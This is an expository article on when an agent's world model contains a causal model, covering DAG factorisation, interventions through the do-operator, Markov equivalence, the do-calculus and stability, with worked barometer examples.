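# When an Agent's World Model Contains a Causal Model: Factorisation over a Directed Acyclic Graph and Stability under the Do-Operator

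## World models, causal models and a worked example

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how its surroundings will develop, including in response to its own actions. The agent can be a robot, a game-playing program, an animal or a person, as long as it chooses between actions and something inside it carries information about what tends to follow them. A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that gives the probabilities of various events both when the system runs undisturbed and when someone intervenes to change part of it. World models are studied mainly in machine learning and robotics, and causal models mainly in statistics and philosophy. Connecting the two requires a criterion for when a world model contains a causal model, and one common proposal sets two conditions on the model's probabilities.

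Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that produce observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *World Models*, define it more strictly, distinguishing a world model from an ordinary predictor by three properties: its predictions depend on the agent's action, it can run on its own output to simulate many steps ahead, and something downstream uses its predictions to make decisions. Both groups of researchers assume that the model is learned, but a designer can also write one by hand.

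### A written model and a learned one

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features define the state: which of five places the robot is in, how tidy the lab is on a scale from 0 to 4, and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether mail is waiting. This gives 400 possible states. For each action, the model must include the probability of every next state given every current one. A move to the adjacent room, for instance, might succeed 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%. The planner uses these probabilities to look for a course of action with high expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

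Written out in full, such a table has 160,000 entries per action. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes a more compact layout, in which each feature has its own small table listing the probabilities of its new value given only the features that influence it.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) let a neural network learn the regularities instead. They divided their agent into a large world model, which learns from recordings of a game, and a small controller, which learns to play. In the car-racing game of a companion paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), one network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network keeps a running summary of what came before and predicts the next list. This second network's probabilities come entirely from what followed what in the recordings, without any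 hand-written rules about steering or friction.

More recent systems do the same with text. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the world model generates the observation that the environment would print after each action the agent is considering, for example that yellow and red paint mix to produce orange. A separate policy picks the action, and a separate critic estimates how good a situation is.

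### Why prediction does not settle what a change would do

A network that learns from recordings learns which events occur together in them. For example, a driving model might be trained on footage of a careful human driver who brakes on noticing trouble outside the camera's view. Braking often comes just before a collision in this footage, so a network that fits the footage well will predict more collisions after braking. That prediction is sound for the human driver, but a machine that used it to decide whether to brake would drive very badly.

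The model takes the action into account but still gets its effect wrong. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) sets out when a model's prediction can be read as the effect of an action. Besides two technical requirements, either the recorded actions must have been random, or no unmeasured factor may have influenced both the action and the outcome once the state is known. Otherwise, they write, the prediction is "only a predictive conditional". The human driver's view of the road is such an unmeasured factor.

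A model that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's own actions still covers only some of the changes one might ask about. The office robot's tables give the result of moving or picking up coffee, but not the result of a colleague jamming the mailroom door. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model that does not capture causal structure may generate plausible futures and still fail as a basis for controlling a machine.

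*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) sorts these questions into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what would happen if someone acted) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had something been different). The two conditions for a causal model concern association and intervention.

### The barometer

A simple example shows the difference between association and intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes it from Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1969. When air pressure drops, a barometer's reading falls, and a storm tends to follow soon after. The falling reading and the storm are correlated, but neither causes the other.

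A variable is a quantity or fact that can take different values, and this story has three of them. Let L stand for whether the air pressure is low, B for whether the barometer falls, and S for whether a storm comes. Each is either yes or no. A conditional probability, written P(Y | X), is the probability of Y among the cases in which X holds, or P(X and Y) divided by P(X). The whole example then fits in a few numbers:

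| Variable | Depends directly on | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| L: pressure is low | nothing in the model | 0.3 |
| B: barometer falls | L | 0.9 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not |
| S: storm comes | L | 0.8 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not |

The middle column describes a graph with two arrows, one from L to B and one from L to S. This is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, a set of variables joined by arrows in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow pointing directly at it, so L is the only parent of both B and S, and L has no parents. The right-hand column lists the mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule that gives a variable's distribution from the values of its parents. The rule can be a short table if the variables are yes-or-no. For continuous variables, such as pressure in millibars, it is a kernel, a function that assigns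 a probability distribution to each combination of the parents' values.

A Bayesian network is a DAG with one such table per variable. Statisticians often use one purely to store and compute probabilities, and its arrows need not stand for causes, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out. The arrows in a causal model do stand for causes, but whether one variable "directly" influences another depends on which variables the model includes. If someone added wind speed, the influence of pressure on storms might run partly or wholly through the wind, and the arrow from L to S might disappear even though the weather hadn't changed.

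Suppose someone sees the barometer fall. The barometer often falls when the pressure is low and rarely falls otherwise, so seeing it fall is evidence that the pressure is low. Low pressure often brings storms, so the observer has good reason to expect one. This inference runs backwards along one arrow, from the barometer to the pressure, and then forwards along the other, from the pressure to the storm. An observer who already knew the pressure would learn nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

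Suppose instead that someone pushes the needle down with a finger. The needle is in the same position as before, but its position no longer carries any information about the air, so low pressure and a storm are each as likely as they were before the push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that observing a variable's value tells us something about its causes, and about the other effects of those causes, because the value arose in the usual way. Setting the variable overrides that process, so its value no longer supports those inferences. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, to distinguish it from observing that X = x.

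Changing the air pressure moves the barometer's needle, but forcing the needle does not change the pressure. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (2018) uses this asymmetry to explain what it means for the pressure to cause the reading. In the example, lowering the air pressure over the region would make both a falling barometer and a storm more likely.

A causal model must supply more than one probability distribution. The observational distribution gives the probabilities when nobody intervenes. An interventional distribution gives them after someone sets a variable to a particular value, and each choice of variable and value has its own distribution.

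This assumes that the weather does not affect where the person pushes the needle. If they checked the air pressure first and pushed the needle down only when the pressure was low, the barometer reading and the storm would stay correlated even though neither influenced the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests avoiding this problem by letting a randomising device decide where the needle goes.

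The difference affects which actions an agent chooses. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dog with a barometer and a button that makes the barometer read high whatever the pressure. High readings normally come before sunshine. A dog that had learned only this association and wanted to go out in the sun would have reason to press the button, but the resulting high reading would not be evidence of coming sunshine.

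### Form, use and correctness

The factorisation condition requires that the model's probabilities split into one mechanism per variable, following some DAG. The stability condition requires that replacing any variable's mechanism with an outside setting leave a well-defined model that fits the same DAG with the arrows into that variable removed. *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) states the two conditions as a pair, though each is much older. In the barometer example, the table provides the three mechanisms, and pushing the needle replaces the mechanism for B and deletes the arrow from L to B.

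Someone who calls an agent's world model causal may mean that it has the form of a causal model, that the agent uses it as one, or that it is correct about the world. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Whether a model has the form of a causal model is a mathematical question. Given its variables, its probabilities and a rule for altering them when someone sets a variable, one can check both conditions without looking at the world or at the agent's behaviour.

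Use concerns what the agent does with the model when it chooses an action. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car has a world model that can generate possible futures, but while driving, its controller reads the model's running summary and does not roll out futures to compare them. The summary still helps the car drive well, so good driving alone would not show whether the agent plans.

An agent can also reason explicitly with a causal model without using its causal content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Cheryl, who believes that she has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at minus 20. If she treats eating a banana as evidence about whether she is deficient,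 her model gives a migraine probability of about 0.65 with the banana and 0.12 without, so she doesn't eat it. If she treats eating it as setting a variable, the probability is 0.26 either way, so she eats it. Both calculations start from the same graph and probability tables, but only the second uses the model's causal content. Philosophers disagree about whether the first is a mistake, or whether an agent who knows that she is choosing would ever have grounds to make it.

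Correctness is a relation between the model and the world. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* opens with a remark by the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer that we can ask of any representation, including a causal model, whether it is faithful to reality. An agent that wrongly believes barometers control the weather could still have an orderly model, with a DAG, a mechanism for each variable and a definite answer to every question about what happens when a variable is set. It could also use the model consistently, for example by moving a barometer's needle to try to make it rain.

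Watching the weather would not necessarily correct it either. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) illustrates this with a model of two variables, weather and barometer. Without the direction of the causal relation, nobody can tell whether moving the barometer by hand will affect the weather. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes a reasoner who weighs the two directions against each other. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything she could observe by watching, so watching leaves her as undecided as before. If she sets the barometer herself, the reading is not evidence for either hypothesis, since she chose it. But the hypotheses now give different probabilities for the weather, so observing the weather can favour one of them.

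## What it means for a model to factorise according to a graph

The factorisation condition concerns the observational distribution. A model meets it if, for some DAG over its variables, the probability of every full combination of values equals a product with one mechanism per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i, and a variable without parents contributes its plain probability. The barometer model has the product P(L) × P(B | L) × P(S | L). The probability of low pressure, a falling barometer and a storm on the same day is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. The same multiplication gives the other seven combinations:

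| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low, barometer falls | 0.216 | 0.054 |
| Pressure low, barometer does not fall | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Pressure not low, barometer falls | 0.007 | 0.063 |
| Pressure not low, barometer does not fall | 0.063 | 0.567 |

Specifying these eight probabilities without a graph takes seven numbers, since they must add up to 1 and the eighth follows from the rest. The product takes five, one for the pressure and two each for the barometer and the storm. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For ten yes-or-no variables, the full list takes 1,023 numbers, while a DAG in which no variable has more than three parents takes at most 63.

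### Factorisation as independence

Five numbers cannot reproduce every possible set of seven, so the product form must exclude some distributions. It excludes those that lack certain independences.

A variable's descendants are the variables one can reach from it by following arrows. The local Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In other words, if one already knows the parents' values, learning about any other non-descendant does not change the variable's probabilities. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019), in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, define a Bayesian network by this condition and derive the product from it. Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues (2013), in *Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, start from the product. Both definitions allow the same distributions.

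The product follows from the independences. Because the graph has no cycles, the variables can be listed so that parents come before their children. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution equals the probability of the first variable, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The variables listed before a given variable include all its parents and none of its descendants. By the local Markov condition, each factor therefore needs to condition only on the variable's parents, which gives the product above.

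For the converse, we pick a variable X and list its non-descendants before it and its descendants after it. We then sum the product over every value of the last descendant, then of the one before it, and so on. The descendants' factors disappear one at a time because the probabilities in each mechanism sum to 1. This leaves P(X | parents of X) multiplied by the non-descendants' factors, whose product is the non-descendants' joint probability. Dividing by that joint probability shows that the probability of X given all its non-descendants equals P(X | parents of X).

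In the barometer graph, the condition requires only that the barometer and the storm be independent given the pressure. The table meets this condition. On low-pressure days, for example, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whether the barometer falls (0.216 out of 0.270) or not (0.024 out of 0.030).

### Complete graphs exclude nothing

The chain rule holds for every distribution and any order of the variables. A DAG in which each variable has all the earlier ones as parents, called a complete DAG, therefore fits any distribution. Lattimore and Ong (2018) note in *A Primer on Causal Analysis* that each missing arrow in a DAG must correspond to an independence in the distribution, but a DAG may have more arrows than are needed to represent the distribution. Saying that a world model "factorises over some DAG" is therefore uninformative unless one also says which arrows are missing.

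The number of arrows one can leave out depends on the order. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, point out that the chain rule leads directly to a DAG's own product only if the order respects its arrows. Suppose someone takes the barometer first, then the storm, then the pressure. The storm needs the barometer as a parent, because its probability is 0.66 when the barometer falls and 0.13 when it does not. The pressure needs both as parents, because the probability that it is low takes four different values:

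| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The result is a complete graph with seven parameters and an arrow from the barometer to the storm, and it reproduces the joint distribution exactly. The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* works through a longer, similar construction. For each variable, the builder looks for the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the remaining earlier ones irrelevant to it. Every step is correct, but when the builder reads the finished arrows as causes, they conclude that something has gone wrong.

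Extra arrows might give such a graph away, since it is less economical than it could be. But economy doesn't settle the matter either.

### Different graphs for the same distribution

By the definition of conditional probability, P(L) × P(B | L) and P(B) × P(L | B) are both equal to the probability of L and B together. Replacing one by the other in the barometer model gives

P(L) × P(B | L) × P(S | L) = P(B) × P(L | B) × P(S | L)

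The right-hand side follows the graph barometer → pressure → storm. The barometer falls with probability 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, and Bayes' rule supplies the new table for the pressure:

| Variable | Parent in the reversed graph | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| B: barometer falls | none | 0.34 |
| L: pressure is low | B | 0.794 if the barometer falls, 0.045 if not |
| S: storm comes | L | 0.8 if pressure is low, 0.1 if not |

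Multiplying these numbers gives back the original eight probabilities. For example, 0.34 × 0.794 × 0.8 is again 0.216. The reversed graph also needs five numbers, so preferring fewer parameters doesn't help us choose between it and the original. The graph storm → pressure → barometer fits equally well, with a storm probability of 0.31 and a low-pressure probability of 0.774 given a storm and 0.087 otherwise.

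DAGs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no amount of passive observation can distinguish them. The smallest case has two variables and one arrow, which can point either way. In *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, Forré and Mooij (2025) plot countries' chocolate consumption against their Nobel laureates per head and find a correlation of 0.69. The arrow could point from chocolate to prizes, because chocolate might help the brain, or from prizes to chocolate, because countries might celebrate their prizes with it. They also list other explanations, including national wealth as a common cause.

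Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders, so checking equivalence does not require listing every independence. The skeleton is the graph with the arrowheads erased. A collider is a variable that two arrows point into, and it is unshielded if no arrow connects the two variables they come from. The three graphs above share the skeleton barometer – pressure – storm and contain no colliders. The graph barometer → pressure ← storm has the same skeleton, but it is not equivalent to them because pressure is an unshielded collider.

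Colliders matter because they reverse the usual pattern of dependence. In a chain or a fork, the outer variables are usually correlated until the middle variable is known. At an unshielded collider, they are independent at first and usually become correlated once the middle variable is known. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students for either their ability or their parents' donations. Even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the population, a student there with rich parents is likely to be less able than the others, because the money may have made up for weaker ability. Reversing the arrows would turn the collider into a fork, which would not produce the same pattern in the data.

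Complete graphs over the same variables are all equivalent, because they have the same skeleton and no unshielded colliders. In some equivalence classes, however, certain arrows point the same way in every graph. Ghassami and colleagues describe the essential graph, which summarises a class by keeping those arrowheads and leaving the other connections undirected. The essential graph for the barometer has no arrowheads.

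Using the wrong member of the class does no harm in passive prediction. A forecaster who believed that barometers control air pressure would still give the right storm probability after every reading, but would wrongly predict from the same tables that pushing the needle changes the chance of a storm.

### When a learned model factorises

A designer can build factorisation into a world model's architecture by giving each variable its own small network that takes only the values of the variable's parents as input. The office robot's compact tables work this way. Training can then change the parameters, but it can't introduce a dependence that the graph rules out. This doesn't guarantee that the graph suits the environment.

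A single large network's output probabilities may factorise even if the network has no separate part for each variable. One can test this from its outputs, for instance by holding the pressure fixed, varying the barometer reading, and checking whether the predicted probability of a storm changes. If it does not, that would show that the probabilities have the product form, but not that the network stores three mechanisms or computes with them. A model that generates its predictions one variable at a time, each conditional on everything before it, automatically factorises over a complete graph, whatever it has learned.

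A trained network will rarely satisfy an independence exactly, so in practice one needs to know how far off it is. Friedman and colleagues give a measure based on mutual information, the average number of bits that learning one variable provides about another. List the variables with parents before children. For each variable, take the mutual information between it and its earlier non-parents, given its parents, and add up the results:

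misfit = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ ; earlier non-parents of Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Each term measures how badly one of the required independences fails. The total is zero exactly when the distribution factorises over the graph.

Suppose a graph has an arrow from the pressure to the barometer and leaves the storm unconnected. The pressure has no earlier variables, and the barometer's only earlier variable is its parent, so both of their terms are zero. The storm has no parents and two earlier non-parents, so its term is the information that the pressure and barometer together provide about the storm. This equals the information the pressure provides alone, because the barometer adds nothing once the pressure is known.

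The uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Without any information a storm has probability 0.31, which gives 0.893 bits. Knowing the pressure leaves 0.722 bits on the 30% of days when it is low and 0.469 bits on the other 70%, an average of 0.545. The difference, and therefore the misfit, is about 0.35 bits. The same calculation for other graphs gives:

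| Graph | Independence it requires | Misfit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| barometer ← pressure → storm | barometer and storm, given pressure | 0 |
| barometer → pressure → storm | barometer and storm, given pressure | 0 |
| pressure → barometer → storm | pressure and storm, given barometer | 0.14 |
| barometer → pressure ← storm | barometer and storm | 0.21 |
| pressure → barometer, storm unconnected | storm and both others | 0.35 |
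| no arrows | all three | 0.80 |

Friedman and colleagues show that the misfit of a distribution P equals the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to any distribution that factorises over the graph. The divergence from P to a distribution Q is the average of log₂(P/Q) under P, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes with a code designed for Q when they follow P. A lemma in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) establishes that we get the closest such distribution by computing each variable's probabilities given its parents from P and multiplying them. With the storm unconnected, this means keeping the tables for pressure and barometer and forecasting a 31% chance of a storm every day.

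Because the misfit is an average, a small value can hide a large error in a rare situation. If the pressure were low on only one day in a thousand, leaving the storm unconnected would add only about 0.002 bits to the misfit. But on that day the model would give a storm a probability of about 10% when the true probability was 80%. The model would therefore be poor for an agent that mainly needs to prepare for such days, even though its misfit is small.

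### Factorised beliefs about a world that does not factorise

An agent's beliefs can factorise according to a DAG even when the world does not follow it. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014) builds a theory of decision-making on this possibility. Its agent has a fixed DAG and access to the true long-run frequencies. The agent forms its beliefs by multiplying together the true probability of each variable given its parents in that DAG. These beliefs satisfy the factorisation condition by construction, but if the DAG is wrong, they may differ from the true joint distribution even though each conditional probability is accurate.

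One of Spiegler's examples is a government that chooses between austerity and fiscal expansion. Growth is high half the time regardless of policy. Debt is high only when the government expands and growth is low, so the true graph is policy → debt ← growth. The government instead believes that debt affects growth, so its graph is policy → debt → growth. It values expansion at 1 and high growth at c. Since policy has no effect on growth, the government should always expand.

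Suppose that it does. Debt is then low in exactly the years when growth is high, and the government concludes that low debt guarantees growth. It expects expansion to bring low debt half the time, for a total value of 1 + c/2. It correctly expects austerity to bring low debt every time, so it concludes that austerity would always bring growth, for a total value of c. If c is greater than 2, austerity looks better and the government abandons expansion, the correct policy.

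As the government turns to austerity, it accumulates years with low debt and low growth, which weakens the correlation that misled it. Its behaviour therefore has to be consistent with the beliefs that this behaviour produces. When c is at least 4, permanent austerity is stable. When c is between 2 and 4, the government must mix austerity and expansion, and at c = 3 it expands half the time.

While the government always expands, the data cannot reveal its mistake. Its beliefs match the true distribution exactly, so the misfit is zero, and it is wrong only about what would happen under a policy it never tries. At c = 3 the misfit is about 0.19 bits, and complete records would reveal the problem, because in low-debt years growth is always high after expansion but high only half the time after austerity. Spiegler gives two reasons why the agent might not notice. It may be so confident in its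 graph that it never looks for correlations the graph rules out. Or its records may be incomplete, each missing either the policy or the growth figure, so that it never sees those two together and has to fill the gaps from their separate relations with debt.

The government's graph has the right skeleton but lacks the collider at debt. If its graph had been equivalent to the true one, the government's beliefs would have matched the true distribution under any policy. Spiegler also notes that adding arrows to the true graph never distorts beliefs, so in his framework distortions come from removing or redirecting arrows.

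### Dawid's warning

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued against treating a graph of independences as a picture of causes. *Beware of the DAG!* (2010) criticises attempts to extract causal conclusions from independences in purely observational data, and calls for a clear separation between formal causal language and intuitive causal assumptions. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) compares an arrow in a probabilistic DAG to a construction line in an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but is not part of the finished house. Dawid observes that it is odd for arrows to represent independence, which is symmetric, and that the equivalence of chains and forks shows that an arrow's direction has no meaning of its own.

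Dawid's main target is causal discovery, in which researchers find the independences in a data set, draw a DAG that represents them and then interpret its arrows as causes. To connect independences to causes, researchers usually state an assumption such as the causal Markov condition, which applies the local Markov condition to the graph of actual causes and which some philosophers dispute. They also commonly assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. If both assumptions hold and no common cause is missing from the variables, observations can support some causal conclusions. For example, an unshielded collider in the data would fix the direction of two arrows. Dawid objects that the causal content comes from the assumptions, which need their own justification, and that the independences cannot provide it.

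Dawid thinks a DAG can represent causes, but that doing so takes "a fresh start, with new semantics". Like Pearl, he thinks those semantics have to specify what happens to the probabilities when someone intervenes.

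## Intervention as the replacement of one mechanism

In Pearl's account, an intervention changes one factor of the product. To set a variable X to the value x, we replace X's mechanism with a rule that gives x probability 1 whatever the values of X's parents, and leave every other mechanism unchanged. This operation is the do-operator, written do(X = x).

The new factor is 1 for combinations in which X has the value x and 0 for all others, so the formula can leave it out. Kang and Tian (2012), in *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks*, call the result a truncated factorisation. For every combination of values in which Xⱼ = x,

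P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable i except j

and every other combination has probability 0. If someone sets several variables at once, all of their factors drop out.

For the barometer, this gives P(L, S | do(B = falls)) = P(L) × P(S | L). The table compares it with what an observer should believe after merely seeing the needle fall:

| | Joint probability with a falling barometer | After seeing it fall | After forcing it down |
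|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low, storm | 0.216 | 0.635 | 0.24 |
| Pressure low, no storm | 0.054 | 0.159 | 0.06 |
| Pressure not low, storm | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.07 |
| Pressure not low, no storm | 0.063 | 0.185 | 0.63 |

The probability of a storm is 0.223/0.34 = 0.656 when the agent sees the needle fall, but if the agent forces the needle down, it stays at the unconditional probability of 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

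Both right-hand columns come from dividing the joint probabilities. Conditioning divides every entry by 0.34, the overall probability that the barometer falls. Intervening divides each entry by the probability of a fall under the barometer's mechanism, which is 0.9 in rows where the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. The second division cancels the barometer's tendency to fall on low-pressure days.

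### Soft interventions

Forcing the needle is a hard intervention, because it fixes the variable's value. A soft intervention gives the variable a different mechanism, which may still involve chance and may have different parents. In the product, the new mechanism replaces the old one and the other factors stay the same.

Suppose rust makes the needle stick, so that it falls on only 60% of low-pressure days instead of 90%. Storms are as common as before, but a falling needle is now slightly weaker evidence of one, since the probability of a storm after seeing it fall is 0.151/0.25 = 0.604. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) gives the example of a health department that recommends higher doses of aspirin. People would still take more for a bad headache than for a mild one, so headache severity remains a parent of the dose, but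 each level of severity now leads to different doses than before.

A soft intervention can also remove a variable's parents without fixing its value. If a coin toss determines the needle's position, that position carries no information about the pressure, and the storm probability is 0.31 whichever way the coin lands. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that, in general, the other variables have the same distribution among the cases where a randomised experiment assigned the value x as they do under do(X = x).

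### Why the altered model is always well defined

The stability condition requires that the altered model be valid and factorise over the graph without the arrows into X. Any model that consists of a finite DAG and complete tables meets this condition. A table is complete if, for every combination of the parents' values, its probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, include completeness in the definition of a Bayesian network.

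Deleting arrows cannot create a cycle, so we can list the variables of the cut graph with parents before children. We then sum the product over each variable in turn, starting with the last. As in the earlier proof that the product form implies the independences, each sum removes one factor, because each factor sums to 1 over its own variable. X's new factor also sums to 1, since it is 1 for the value x and 0 for every other value. The total is therefore 1, and no factor is negative, so the product is a probability distribution.

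The earlier proof also showed that each factor in such a product is its variable's probability given its parents, so the new distribution factorises over the cut graph. (Where a combination of the parents' values has probability zero, that conditional probability is undefined, and we can let the table supply it.)

The proof does not require the new factor to fix a value, so it also covers soft interventions, provided that the new graph has no cycles. It makes no assumptions about the world. A world model stored as a DAG with complete tables, and altered by replacing mechanisms, is automatically stable. Stability is a more demanding condition for a model that computes its response to interventions in another way, such as a neural network that takes the intervention as an extra input.

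### The deterministic version

Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves the counterpart for models without probabilities. Here each mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from its parents and a background state, which stands for everything the model does not explain. If the graph is acyclic, each background state allows exactly one assignment of values that satisfies all the equations, and we can find it by computing each variable after its parents. Replacing some of the functions with constants leaves the graph acyclic, so the altered model also has exactly one solution for each background state.

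In one of Makhija's examples, A takes its value u from the background, B is A plus a background term, and C is twice B. The graph is A → B → C. Under do(B = 7), A is still u, B is 7, C is 14, and only the arrow from B to C remains.

Deleting arrows and replacing functions are different operations, although people often describe an intervention as either one and treat them as the same. Makhija points out that deleting the arrows into A does not distinguish do(A = 0) from do(A = 1). Suppose we draw an arrow from one variable to another exactly when changing the first alone can change the second's computed value. Makhija proves that replacing the functions and then drawing the graph gives the same result as drawing the graph and then deleting the arrows. This can fail if a designer supplies a graph with unused arrows, because deleting the arrows into X leaves the unused arrows elsewhere in place.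 The altered model is still valid, but its graph shows more dependence than there is.

Makhija also shows that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and that when two interventions set the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier one. An intervention can change an outcome only if it acts on the outcome itself or on one of its ancestors, the variables from which a path of arrows leads to the outcome. Makhija checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

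Choosing the background state at random restores the probabilities. For the barometer, we could draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 each day and let the needle fall if the number is below 0.9 on a low-pressure day or below 0.1 on any other day. Forré and Mooij prove that every causal Bayesian network has an equivalent form of this kind. The barometer is not an ancestor of the storm, so forcing the needle in this version does not change the weather on any day.

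### The do-calculus

The truncated factorisation requires the table of every unset variable. Someone who has never recorded the air pressure lacks some of these tables. Pearl's do-calculus of 1995 consists of three rules for rewriting a probability that involves do. In some cases, these rules can remove do and leave only probabilities of observed variables.

The rules rely on d-separation, a test that finds independences in a graph. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. The known variables block a path if one of them lies on it and is not a collider there, or if the path contains a collider that is unknown and has no known descendants. If they block every path between Y and Z, they d-separate Y from Z, and Y and Z are then independent given the known variables in every distribution that factorises over the graph.

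Suppose someone has set the variables X and then observed the variables W, and we want the probability of Y. Each of these sets may contain several variables, and X and W may be empty.

1. Observing Z as well makes no difference if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. For example, a forecaster who knows the pressure can ignore the barometer.
2. Setting Z has the same effect on the probability of Y as observing it if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Setting the pressure low and observing that it is low both give a storm probability of 0.8, because nothing connects the pressure to the storm once the arrows out of the pressure have gone. The barometer fails this test, because the path through the pressure still connects it to the storm.
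3. Setting Z makes no difference if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W once the arrows into X have gone. Removing the arrow into the barometer isolates it, so forcing the needle leaves the storm probability at 0.31.

The exception for ancestors of W matters when the observations include an effect of Z. Suppose a clerk copies each barometer reading into a logbook. Given an entry of "falling", the probability of a storm is normally 0.656, but only 0.31 if somebody forced the needle. The rule accounts for this difference by keeping the arrow from the pressure to the barometer.

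Forré and Mooij derive all three rules by adding an intervention node for each variable that someone might set, with an arrow into that variable. The node has one idle value, which leaves the variable's usual mechanism in place, and one more value for each setting. The extended graph is still acyclic and its tables are complete, so d-separation applies to it. Rule 1 is d-separation in the cut graph. Rule 2 holds when X, W and Z d-separate Y from Z's intervention node, since it then makes no difference to Y whether Z got its value naturally or by intervention. Rule 3 holds when X and W alone d-separate Y from that node.

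The rules therefore follow from the factorisation, the replacement of mechanisms and ordinary probability theory, without further causal assumptions. Conditional probabilities are undefined when the conditioning event has probability zero, and Forré and Mooij state the conditions the rules need to handle such events.

Someone who knows the barometer's graph but has no pressure records can still use these rules to work out how forcing the needle would affect storms. By rule 3, storms would occur at their ordinary frequency. Chen and Darwiche list the do-calculus among the complete methods. This means that, under suitable positivity conditions, repeated use of the rules will produce a formula for any effect that the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine. The formula may be wrong if the graph contains an error.

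### How stability can fail

The proof of stability assumed an acyclic graph, complete tables and a new mechanism that the model can accommodate. If any of these is missing, a model can fail the condition.

A soft intervention can create a cycle if it adds a parent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' definition of an intervention allows new parents and does not explicitly rule out cycles. Suppose an engineer puts the barometer in a sealed chamber, with a pump that makes the pressure low exactly when the barometer falls. The barometer is now a parent of the pressure as well as its child. If we multiply the mechanisms as before, the combinations in which the pressure is low and the barometer falls add up to 0.9, and so do those in which neither happens. The total is 1.8, so these products are not probabilities. If the pump did the reverse, the total would be 0.2. To avoid cycles, we can allow only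 new parents that are not descendants of the variable, or give each variable a separate copy for each moment, so that today's reading affects tomorrow's pressure. Systems with genuine cycles need a different theory.

A model may also restrict its mechanisms to a family that excludes fixed values. Suppose the barometer reading follows a normal distribution centred on the true pressure, and the software accepts only positive variances. Fixing the reading at 980 millibars would require a variance of zero. The altered distribution exists, but it lies outside the family, so the stability condition fails if "valid model" means a member of that family. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use log-normal distributions in their aspirin model, which also exclude fixed values, and they go outside that family to assign a dose. Forré and Mooij's definition avoids the problem by turning a variable that someone sets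 into an input, which needs no distribution.

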